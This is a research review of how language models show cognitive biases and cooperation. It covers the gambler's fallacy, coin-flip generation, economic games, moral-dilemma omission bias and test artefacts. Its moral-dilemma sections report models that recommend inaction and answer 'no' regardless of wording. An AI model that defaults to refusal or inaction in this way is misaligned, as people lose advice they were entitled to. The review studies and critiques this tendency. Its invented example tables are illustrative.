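A fair coin produces HHHHH and HTHHT with probability 1/32 each. But a two-headed coin always produces HHHHH and never HTHHT, so it is reasonable to judge HHHHH less random. Someone can make that judgment and still know that a fair coin's next flip is equally likely to be heads or tails.

Bets are more direct evidence. Rachel Croson and James Sundali watched videotapes of gamblers in a casino and found small but significant biases in the same directions as in laboratory studies. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, cites their work along with research that found the gambler's fallacy in judges' decisions. In roulette, red and black pay the same, so betting against a streak costs no more than betting with it. But if gamblers bet on a color more often after a streak of the other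 color than at other times, that is still evidence that they expect the streak to end.

Betting records can mislead too. Miller and Sanjurjo cite a 2014 study of online gambling in which the gambler's fallacy produced what looked like hot hands. Gamblers on a winning run expected their luck to turn, so they chose safer bets, which they won more often.

### CogMir's question about repeated losses

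In CogMir's question, the model has repeatedly lost with B. Switching to A counts as the gambler's fallacy. The model must also explain its choice in ten words.

The prompt states that A and B each have a 50% chance, which is the fact the question is supposed to test. A model can therefore avoid the fallacy by repeating that figure, even if it would not have worked out the odds itself. Switching is also not an error in itself, because A and B are equally good bets. Studies of casino records address this second problem by comparing bets made after a streak with other bets, but CogMir has no control condition for this question.

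The scoring is also reversed. If B was wrong every time, A was right every time, so the streak consists of As. In Liu and colleagues' coin example, a person who has seen three heads expects tails. A model with the same fallacy would expect B here, and so would have a reason to stay with B. Switching to A follows the streak, as someone with the hot-hand belief would. A model that committed the gambler's fallacy every time would therefore score 0%.

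GPT-3.5 nearly always switched. According to Liu and colleagues, it treated switching as something that might improve its odds. That is a mistake about chance, but not clearly the gambler's fallacy. GPT-3.5 may also have followed a pattern of changing an answer after learning that it was wrong, which works well on ordinary tests.

The zeros are just as hard to interpret. A model that understood the odds and chose at random would switch half the time. In only 20 answers, the chance that it never switched would be about one in a million. One possible reason for the zeros is a fixed preference for an option. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked Llama 3 to flip a coin 660 times at temperatures from 0 to 1, and it answered "heads" every time. To detect such a preference, a tester can add a version in which the model has been losing with A:

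| What the model does | Switches after losing with B | Switches after losing with A |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers B | 0% | 100% |
| Keeps its last answer, for example because it is "due" | 0% | 0% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always changes a losing answer | 100% | 100% |

The other possible reason is that the evaluators scored the explanations. Liu and colleagues write that the six models correctly recognised each choice as independent of the earlier ones. If a correct explanation was enough to avoid counting as biased, a model could have switched half the time and still scored 0%. The result would then show that the six models could explain independence when given the odds, but it would be little evidence of what they would do without the odds.

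### Asking for a probability, or putting money at stake

A better question describes a familiar device, leaves the model to work out the odds and asks for a number. For example, the prompt could be "A roulette wheel has 18 red pockets, 18 black and one green. Inspectors tested it this morning and found no fault. The last six spins were all black. What is the probability that the next spin is red?" The control prompt replaces the six blacks with three reds and three blacks in mixed order. The correct answer to both is 18/37, or about 0.486.

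The bias score is the mean answer after the streak minus the mean answer in the control. If a model's means are 0.56 and 0.49, the score is 0.07, in the direction of the gambler's fallacy. A negative score would suggest the hot-hand belief. A model that answers 0.50 both times is slightly too high, because the wheel has a green pocket, but its score is zero because the streak didn't change its answer. The tester should also reverse the colours and vary the length of the streak, since the fallacy predicts a larger shift after a longer streak.

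To test a choice instead, the tester can make the mistaken option pay less. Suppose a coin has just landed heads five times, and a correct bet wins $10 on heads but a smaller amount, $x, on tails. Betting on tails pays more on average only if the probability of tails is above 10/(10 + x).

| Prize for tails | Tails is the better bet only if its probability is above | Average cost of choosing tails with a fair coin |
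|---|---|---|
| $9 | 53% | $0.50 |
| $7 | 59% | $1.50 |
| $5 | 67% | $2.50 |

A model that takes tails for $7 but not for $5 is acting as if tails had a chance of between 59% and 67%. The control condition offers the same bet after a mixed run of heads and tails, because a model might take the worse bet for some other reason, such as favoring the word "tails" or misreading the prizes. The money is imaginary, so the test shows which bet the model selects, not how it would handle real money.

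### What models do with random sequences

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to imagine tossing an unbiased coin 150 times, with the last toss landing heads, and to give the probability of tails on the next toss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered correctly in all 100 trials. This result is clearer than CogMir's because the models had to give a number, but the question is easy because the word "unbiased" implies the odds and the models are told about only one head, not a streak.

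Models do much worse when they have to produce random results. Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked six models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families to flip 20 coins and write down the outcomes. In eight flips, a fair coin alternates between heads and tails an average of 3.5 times out of a possible seven. People alternate about 4.2 times, and most of the models alternated around 5 times, even at high temperatures. They almost never wrote three heads in a row, which happens about twice in 20 fair flips if overlapping runs count separately. Over 94% of the models' sequences began with heads, compared with about 80% of those that people make up. Adding the word "fair" to the prompt changed little.

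This looks like an exaggerated gambler's fallacy, but the answer's format had a surprisingly large effect. Llama 3 alternated 65% of the time with spaces between the flips but only 38% without them, which made its sequences too streaky. A belief that tails are due should not depend on spacing. Van Koevering and Kleinberg also had models continue the beginnings of sequences the models had generated earlier. The continuations matched the originals only about half the time, as expected by chance, so the models were not generally reciting stored sequences. Llama 3 was a partial exception, since it began 97.4% of its sequences with HTHH.

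Anyone repeating this experiment should pool the flips from all sequences before computing how often heads follows heads. Computing the rate for each short sequence and then averaging those rates would make even a fair coin appear to show the fallacy, as Miller and Sanjurjo explain.

Newer models still have trouble with single coin flips. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models chose heads and tails about equally often in one language but nearly always chose the same side in another. Kimi-K2.5 and Doubao Seed 1.6 strongly preferred one side without choosing it every time. When asked for a random whole number from −10 to 10, most models chose 3, 7, −3 and −7 too often. Most did well on random four-digit PINs, so the difficulty varies with the task. Because a single flip has no history, a preference for one side cannot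 be the gambler's fallacy, but it could easily distort a test for it.

Repeated betting is closer to a real gambler's situation. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), language models played slot machines, in some conditions with bets of varying size. The researchers used published definitions to write thirty expressions typical of problem gambling, fixed the list before using it, and searched the models' explanations for them. Some expressions are broad enough to appear in sensible decisions. "My strategy" and "my plan" count towards an illusion of control, so a model that wrote "my plan is to stop now" could raise its score. Counting such expressions can show that models reproduce gamblers' language, but not that they misjudge the odds.

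### Errors that faded as models improved

A model can thus state the odds of a coin correctly and still simulate its flips badly. A broader question is whether models generally stop making errors on problems with a computable answer as they improve. The earliest evidence comes from reasoning puzzles. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The study also used semantic illusions, such as asking how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although Noah built the ark.

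The published version of the study, written with Michal Kosinski of the Stanford Graduate School of Business, covers ten generations of OpenAI models. At first, larger models made more of the intuitive mistakes that people make. The pattern reversed with ChatGPT, and the chat versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers stopped them from writing out their reasoning. Since greater size alone had made the errors more human-like, something else about the newer models, possibly their post-training, must have helped remove them. The models could also have learned the answers, because the problems were famous by then.

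*CogBias* cites this research as evidence that GPT models commit the gambler's fallacy when predicting sequences. But the tests in that research were reflection problems and semantic illusions, neither of which involves predicting a sequence.

Bini and colleagues provide a broader comparison. They put sixteen questions from research on human judgement to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, 100 times each. Ten of the questions concern beliefs, such as estimates of probability. The other six concern preferences, such as whether to take a risk or wait for a larger reward. An answer counted as rational if it followed probability theory or expected utility theory, and as human-like if it matched the most common mistake in people. For the largest models, the number of questions on which one kind of answer clearly dominated was:

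| Model | Beliefs: mostly rational (of 10) | Preferences: mostly human-like (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

Newer models were also 41 percentage points more likely than older models from the same companies to answer belief questions rationally, but 27 points more likely to give human-like answers to preference questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of the ten belief questions right, while its successor got all ten. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, and Claude 3 Opus did so for four.

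Size had a similar effect. Larger models were 24 points more likely than smaller ones of the same generation to give rational answers about beliefs, and 33 points less likely to give them about preferences. Their answers about preferences were also human-like 22 points more often, but that difference was not statistically significant. The comparison by size is rough because several companies do not publish the sizes of their models. All twelve models date from 2022 to 2024, so the study shows how models changed over those years but not how current ones behave.

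### Social content or checkable answers

These results count against CogMir's split between social and other biases. None of the sixteen questions is about getting along with other people, so if models resembled people only in their social biases, the large models should have been rational throughout. Yet all four showed ambiguity aversion, as many people do, in every trial. Offered a prize for drawing a red ball, they chose an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with an unknown mixture. They made the same choice when the prize was for a black ball. No belief about the unknown urn can justify strictly preferring the known one both times, because if red is less likely in the unknown urn, black is more likely.

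The simpler account, that developers train models to get checkable answers right, fits better. A belief question has one correct answer, which training can reward, but most of the preference questions have no wrong answer on their own. In one pair, the model first receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. It then receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer the same final amounts, a certain $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure amount in the first case and gambled in the second, as most people do. Either choice could be sensible, but together they are inconsistent, so grading each answer separately would reveal no error.

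Bini and colleagues similarly conjecture that more data and computing power help large models find the statistical truth, while training on human feedback makes their preferences more human-like. They did not test either idea, and newer models differ from older ones in too many ways for a comparison between them to show whether either is right.

Familiarity with the textbook cannot be the whole explanation. When Bini and colleagues told the models to act as rational investors, rational answers to the preference questions rose by about 4 points. On three of those questions, they also gave the models a summary of the classic research on people's mistakes about risk and told them to avoid those mistakes. Rational answers were then 29 points less common than with the investor instruction alone.

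Models also get some checkable answers wrong. In one belief question, a small urn and a large urn contain the same proportions of red and green beads. A person must guess the majority colour after drawing either nine beads from the small urn or 15 from the large one, putting each bead back. More draws give a better chance of guessing correctly, but GPT-4 chose the small urn in all 100 trials. Models also err in Wason's number game by proposing one-sided tests.

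Forecasting shows how narrow the improvement can be. Bini and colleagues showed six models charts of a series in which each value depends partly on the one before:

x(t) = ρ × x(t − 1) + a random shock

Here ρ measures how strongly the past carries over. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast for the next step is 10. For five steps ahead, it is 0.2⁵ × 50, or almost zero. People forecast as if ρ were larger than it is, an error that resembles the hot-hand belief. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash did the same. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the correct forecasts for the next step, but their five-step forecasts also gave the past too much weight. Telling them that the series followed an equation of this form made even their one-step forecasts worse.

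## Measuring generosity and cooperation directly

The tests described so far record how warmly a model rates someone, whose answer it adopts or what odds it states. The model can't give anything away in these tests, so a bias score is at best indirect evidence of prosocial choices. Economic games measure those choices directly. The prompt states what each option pays every player, so the tester knows how much the model gives up and how much others gain, and can change either amount to see whether the choice changes.

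### Four games and how people play them

The table uses Li and Shirado's payoffs. The human averages come mostly from meta-analyses. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) use the same meta-analyses as baselines.

| Game | Rules | What people do |
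|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | One player has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. | Give 28% on average |
| Ultimatum game | One player offers a partner a share of 100 points. If the partner rejects the offer, both get nothing. | Offer 40% on average and reject 16% of offers |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Two players have 100 points each. Each keeps them or gives them to the other, who receives double. | Cooperate 37% of the time in a single round, and 20–50% across studies |
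| Public goods game | Four players have 100 points each. Each keeps them or puts them in a pot, which the experimenters double and split equally. | Contribute 38% on average. In repeated games, they start near 50% and fall to about 15% by the tenth round |

The dictator game is the simplest measure of generosity because the partner cannot respond. In the ultimatum game, the partner can reject the offer, so an offer may come from generosity or fear of rejection. People offer 40% in the ultimatum game but give only 28% in the dictator game, which suggests that some of the ultimatum offer is meant to avoid rejection. The partner's decision to accept or reject measures willingness to lose points to punish an unfair offer.

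In the prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 200 points if both give and 100 if both keep. If only one gives, that player earns 0 and the other earns 300. Giving therefore leaves a player with 100 fewer points whatever the partner does, even though both players earn more when both give than when both keep.

The public goods game has the same structure with more players. If each player has an endowment e and contributes c, and the n players contribute C in total, a player earns

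payoff = (e − c) + m × C / n

where m is the number by which the experimenters multiply the pot. Here e = 100, m = 2 and n = 4. Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth keeps everything. The pot holds 300 points, the experimenters double it to 600, and each player receives 150. The three contributors end with 150 each and the fourth with 250. Had the fourth player contributed as well, all four would have earned 200.

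| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

A player who contributes always loses 50 points and gives the other three players 150 points in total. The player therefore gives up a third of a point for each point the others gain, compared with half a point in the prisoner's dilemma and a whole point in the dictator game. A model that cooperates in 90% of public goods games but gives away 30% as a dictator may still be consistent, because it gives up three times as much in the dictator game for each point others gain. Human baselines are likewise useful only if the people played for similar payoffs. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for the features inside a model that drive giving, also has the player give up a third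 of what others gain, but uses endowments of $20.

### How chat models compare with people

Several of the early comparisons listed in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) found chat models fairer or more cooperative than people. GPT-4o fits this pattern, giving away exactly half of its points in 99 of 100 trials of Li and Shirado's dictator game.

GPT-4o was also generous towards real people. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (2025), used a version of the trust game. One player invests 10 points in another, the experimenters triple them, and the receiver decides how many of the 30 to return. GPT-4o returned 19.1 points on average, while human receivers in the same groups returned 11.4, or 38% of the 30 points, close to the usual baseline of 37%.

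More recent models differ so much that no single comparison with people holds for all of them. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, including ten cooperation games that were mostly prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. These are some of the average cooperation rates:

| Developer | Model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39–40% |
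| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. But cooperation rates among OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7%, so knowing the developer is not enough to predict how a particular model will play. The rates also show no steady trend. They rose from one Gemini generation to the next but fell among OpenAI's small models.

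These averages also depend on the partners. After its partner had cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time, and after its partner had defected, only 4.5%. If a partner cooperates in a share q of the rounds, Opus should therefore cooperate in about

0.928q + 0.045(1 − q)

of them, apart from the first round. That is 84% with a partner who cooperates 90% of the time and 22% with one who cooperates 20% of the time. The largest models in the study played only scripted partners, in one game per pairing, while the smaller ones also played each other, so small differences between the two groups mean little. Different partners cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, however, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

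Bin Tareaf compared twelve open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, with human results over ten rounds. A model counted as matching people if its average fell within a margin set before the experiment. In the first round of the public goods game, eight of the eleven models with enough data contributed about as much as people do, but none did by the last round. Human contributions normally fall sharply, whereas seven of the models contributed more at the end than at the start, three did not change and only one contributed less. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no model's cooperation rate fell within the human range of 20–50%. Two models hardly ever cooperated, and the other ten cooperated at least 73% of the time.

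Part of this difference may come from the make-up of the groups. People often contribute as long as others do, and cut back when they see someone free-riding. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, copies of one model played together and tended to make similar choices, so a generous copy rarely met a free rider. A fairer comparison would put each model in a group whose other members repeat the contributions of human players.

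### Partners, stakes and wording

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20-round games of the prisoner's dilemma with scripted partners. They cooperated in 91% of rounds with a generous partner, which always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. They cooperated in 18% of rounds with an extortionist partner, which cooperated just often enough to give the models a reason to keep cooperating. Reputation mattered less, as the models cooperated 62% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 42% with those described as competitive.

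Cooperating with a generous partner can be profitable because it keeps the partner cooperating. That incentive is gone in the last round, so cooperation there is better evidence of generosity than the average over the game. People cooperate in about 10–20% of final rounds when they know how long the game lasts. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from above 54% in round nine to zero in round ten. Against generous scripted partners in the 20-round game, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 never did. Two models can therefore have similar average cooperation rates, as these two did (57% and 54%), but treat a partner very differently in the last round.

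The number of earlier rounds included in the prompt can also affect cooperation. In one game from *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when the prompt included one earlier round and 25% when it included 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated every time in both conditions. Li and Shirado found that o1 cooperated more when the stakes were raised by giving everyone more points at the start, although the relative payoffs stayed the same.

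Wording that carries no information about the game can have effects just as large. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prompt, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Describing the player as self-interested eliminated cooperation in Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B. This response is more reasonable, since the prompt told the model what kind of player to be, but it shows how easily a persona prompt can determine the result.

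### Altruism and inaction in moral dilemmas

Researchers can also set self-interest against the interests of others by asking what someone should do. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked people and chat models such questions in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. The models advised a person in some prompts and answered as if they were a participant in others.

In Study 1, a representative sample of 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, which set self-interest against the good of a group. The other 13 set costs and benefits against moral rules. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) gives examples of these, including whether to allow medically assisted suicide and whether to expose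 unethical practices at work.

In the collective action problems, the models gave more altruistic answers than the participants did. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing over acting. They usually recommended inaction, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, such as staying in a disliked job that helps many people. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the models would average about 75% and people about 50%. The models would look much more altruistic,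 although they were no more willing than people to act for someone else. A test of altruism should therefore make the altruistic option require action in half of its questions, and report the two halves separately.

Study 2, with 474 new participants, separated a preference for inaction from a preference for answering "no". Suppose a roommate needs help while you are on an important call. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and another asks whether you stay on the call. Someone who answers "no" to both has contradicted themselves. By rewording the dilemmas this way, Cheung and colleagues confirmed the omission bias and also found that most of the models leaned towards "no" however the question was put, so rewording it could reverse their advice. People did not show this tendency. According to the preprint of *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*,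 GPT-4o was the exception among the models.

For Study 3, the researchers adapted everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and presented them to 491 participants. The models again showed both biases. According to 404 Media, the wording changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. The researchers preregistered the second and third studies. A fourth study compared models before and after fine-tuning to look for the source of the biases.

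The models gave up nothing by answering, and giving advice is not a sacrifice anyway. The studies show which choices models recommend and how much those recommendations depend on how a question is asked.

### Measuring omission bias apart from the outcome

A model that answers "no" to a single dilemma may prefer inaction, or it may prefer the outcome that inaction brings. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and left it badly injured and suffering. In the first version, a friend is waiting for permission to put the deer down, and the question is whether the driver will tell the friend to do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend.

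Someone who wants the deer put down should answer "yes" and then "no", while someone who wants it left alive should answer "no" and then "yes". Two "no" answers favour inaction both times, although the deer lives in one case and dies in the other. Lee and colleagues count such pairs as omission bias, and two "yes" answers as action bias. The table shows the percentage of pairs in each category.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
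|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| Random answers | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The larger model had less omission bias in all three families where Lee and colleagues compared two sizes. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least, but it often chose action both times, so its answers still depended on the framing. The researchers kept only scenarios on which five simulated moral philosophers disagreed, so the rates do not describe dilemmas in general. The average omission rate was about 12% on the scenarios they left out and 30% on those they kept.

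Lee and colleagues also tested four changes to the prompt. Omission bias fell on average when the model reasoned step by step or first stated a relevant moral principle. It rose when the model had to argue against its first answer or imagine the reverse situation. The two prompts that reduced omission bias also produced more pairs in which the model chose action both times, so some of the improvement may have been a shift toward a bias for action.

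The design has one important gap. In both versions, inaction means answering "no", so a model that says "no" to everything gets an omission rate of 100%. This is the same tendency that Cheung and colleagues found in Study 2. Two more questions for each scenario would separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word:

| Question | Always answers "no" | Always prefers inaction | Wants the deer put down |
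|---|---|---|---|
| The friend is waiting. Will you tell the friend to do it? | No | No | Yes |
| The friend is waiting. Will you leave the deer as it is? | No | Yes | No |
| The friend is about to do it. Will you stop the friend? | No | No | No |
| The friend is about to do it. Will you let the friend go ahead? | No | Yes | Yes |

### Does training for reasoning reduce cooperation?

Li and Shirado's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 suggested that training for reasoning makes models less cooperative. They also tested three other pairs. Each cell below gives the results without and then with reasoning, each based on 100 trials.

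| Models | Share given as dictator | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

Every figure is lower with reasoning, but the size of the drop varies widely. Claude still cooperated almost every time, while DeepSeek-V3 cooperated little even without reasoning. In the dictator game, the reasoning models were also closer to the human average of 28%, because they exceeded it by less.

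In groups that mixed GPT-4o and o1 over ten rounds, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding. GPT-4o then cooperated less, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a different public goods game, in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each. In every round, each copy also chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and one where they could not. Four models without reasoning training contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3. They punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

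This looks like strong support for Li and Shirado, except for the results from o3-mini, which was tested at three levels of reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, when it should have fallen if reasoning itself made models selfish. The rise is weak evidence, though, because the high-effort result comes from a single run.

Most of these comparisons are between separately trained models, which may differ in many ways. Turning reasoning on and off in one model is a cleaner test of what reasoning does at the time of answering, and the effects have been small. In Li and Shirado's two cooperation games, turning reasoning on lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation by four and six percentage points. In Affonso's study, it changed Claude Haiku 4.5's result by half a point and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by two points.

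Instructions to reason can have a much larger effect. When Bin Tareaf asked Qwen3-8B to think step by step, its cooperation fell by 99 points. Li and Shirado's fifteen-step prompt also made GPT-4o much less cooperative. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest". The original prompt had not told the model to pursue its own interest, so cooperation may have fallen because the steps added that goal rather than because the model deliberated.

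*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and predicts that if reasoning makes models follow the stated incentives, it should increase defection where defecting earns more and cooperation where cooperating earns more. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* includes a suitable test, the harmony game, in which a player earns more by cooperating whatever the partner does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time, and they sometimes defected because they were copying an uncooperative partner. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always cooperated.

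This fits the prediction and counts against one of Li and Shirado's explanations, that models may have inherited a competitive outlook from reasoning techniques first developed for games such as poker. A player with that outlook might defect even at its own expense. Cooperation did not fall in the prisoner's dilemma either, where the three newer models cooperated in 52–57% of rounds and the older ones in 43–57%. However, the newer models differ from the older ones in other ways besides reasoning, and they also had to explain every choice.

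In the last round, GPT-5.2 defected against a generous partner, which earned more than cooperating. Claude 4.6 had the same incentive but never defected, so incentives alone do not explain the models' behavior. Both are reasoning models, so the difference probably comes from some other part of their training. The large drops in the 2024 and 2025 models are real, but they do not show that training for reasoning generally makes models less cooperative.

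### What does a gift cost a model?

A person who gives away $30 in a laboratory goes home with $30 less, but a model that writes "30" loses nothing, and usually nobody receives anything. By the definition used here, the model's answer is at most a description of a prosocial choice. It may show that the model would give, or only that it has learned which answer people approve of.

In the dictator game, what people approve of differs from what they do, so a model's gifts can be roughly compared with both. Participants in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) rated an even split as the most socially appropriate gift, whether a person or a language model made the decision. People give 28% on average, so GPT-4o's habit of giving exactly half matches the norm better than it matches human behaviour. But a generous player might also split equally, so a tester who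 knows only that a model gave half cannot tell whether it was being generous or reciting the norm.

A tester can at least check whether the model takes the payoffs into account. Giving up points is a sacrifice, even within the game, only if the model would otherwise prefer to have more. Bin Tareaf offered models between 10 and 50 points in an ultimatum game where they would get 40 for rejecting the offer. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points. Since it accepted fewer points when it could have had more, its generosity in other games is not evidence that it is willing to make a sacrifice. Only one of the twelve models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, chose according to the payoffs, rejecting nearly all offers up to 37 and accepting those of 40 or more.

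Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o play with people, who received the points it returned. This solved half of the problem, but the model still had no use for the points it gave up. An agent task could solve the other half, because an agent working towards a goal can need what it gives away. Affonso points out that nobody has yet tested whether the tendencies in these games carry over to natural-language interactions with real economic stakes.

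Suppose an agent has to repair 20 faults in a program and may run the program's tests 100 times. A second agent, working for someone else, has used up its own runs and asks for 20. The tester first measures how many faults the agent repairs with 100 runs and with 80, so the cost of sharing is known. The tester then varies that cost and also asks the model, in a separate conversation, what it would do. The results might look like this:

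| Situation | Share of trials in which the agent gives 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Hypothetical question, sharing costs two repairs | 95% |
| Real task, the agent has 20 runs to spare | 92% |
| Real task, sharing costs two repairs | 40% |
| Real task, sharing costs six repairs | 5% |

In this invented example, the model shares what it does not need and greatly overstates what it would give up. If the real and hypothetical sharing rates were equal when the model had to give up the same amount, the hypothetical question would be a good substitute for the task and easier to run.

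The task needs a control condition in which the second agent asks for the runs but has already finished its work. If a model gives just as often in that condition, it is complying with requests whether or not they help anyone. The instructions also have to say that the agent may share its runs. Otherwise, a model might refuse out of loyalty to the user who assigned the repairs. Even with permission, the user loses something when the agent shares, because the faults that remain are in the user's program. The task therefore measures how far a model will set back its assigned goal to help someone else, which is not quite the same as a person giving away their own money.

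## Checking that a result is not an artefact of the test

A control condition rules out only some misleading results. A model may give away half its points, or rate someone more favourably after lending them a pen, only because the prompt resembles a famous experiment. It might also answer differently if the tester reworded the question, or refuse to answer more often in one condition than in another. A tester can check for each problem by changing one feature of the test and running it again.

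*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, by the independent researcher Joy Bose, checks for such artefacts in seven classic experiments. Bose named the set of tests PsyAgentBench and released the data from all 41,904 trials. Five of the tests went into the main results, and the other two failed for reasons that could affect many other experiments.

### Twelve versions of one experiment

PsyAgentBench varies three features of each test:

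| Feature | Settings |
|---|---|
| Label | Named: the prompt includes the name of the experiment. Blind: the same task appears as a routine exercise. |
| Content | Textbook: the original task. Invented: made-up content with the same structure. |
| Persona prompt | None; "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly"; or "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others" |

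Together these factors give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions, each with 120 to 160 usable answers. In the textbook version of Asch's experiment, the scripted group gives a wrong answer about the lengths of lines. The invented version replaces this task with matching strings of made-up symbols. An effect that appears only in the named condition depends on the label. If the effect shrinks when the content is invented, the model was probably relying on what it had learned about the original experiment.

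The next table shows results from four of the five main tests, run without a persona prompt on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Zero means no effect. Bose fixed the human baselines before collecting the data.

| Test | People | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
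| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

### Effects that need the label

In the blind condition, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group. When an effect is absent from all n answers, a common estimate of the highest plausible rate (the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval) is

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

The model showed no conformity in 120 answers, so its true conformity rate is unlikely to be above 3.1%. With only 20 answers, this upper limit would have been 16%, and the same result would have been much weaker evidence that the model doesn't conform.

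When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the model followed the group in 83.3% of trials on the textbook task. It had judged the lines correctly, and in some answers it gave the correct length and then wrote that it would follow the group anyway. Two Llama models conformed in fewer than 1% of trials on the same test, whether or not the prompt named the experiment, so the name does not affect every model.

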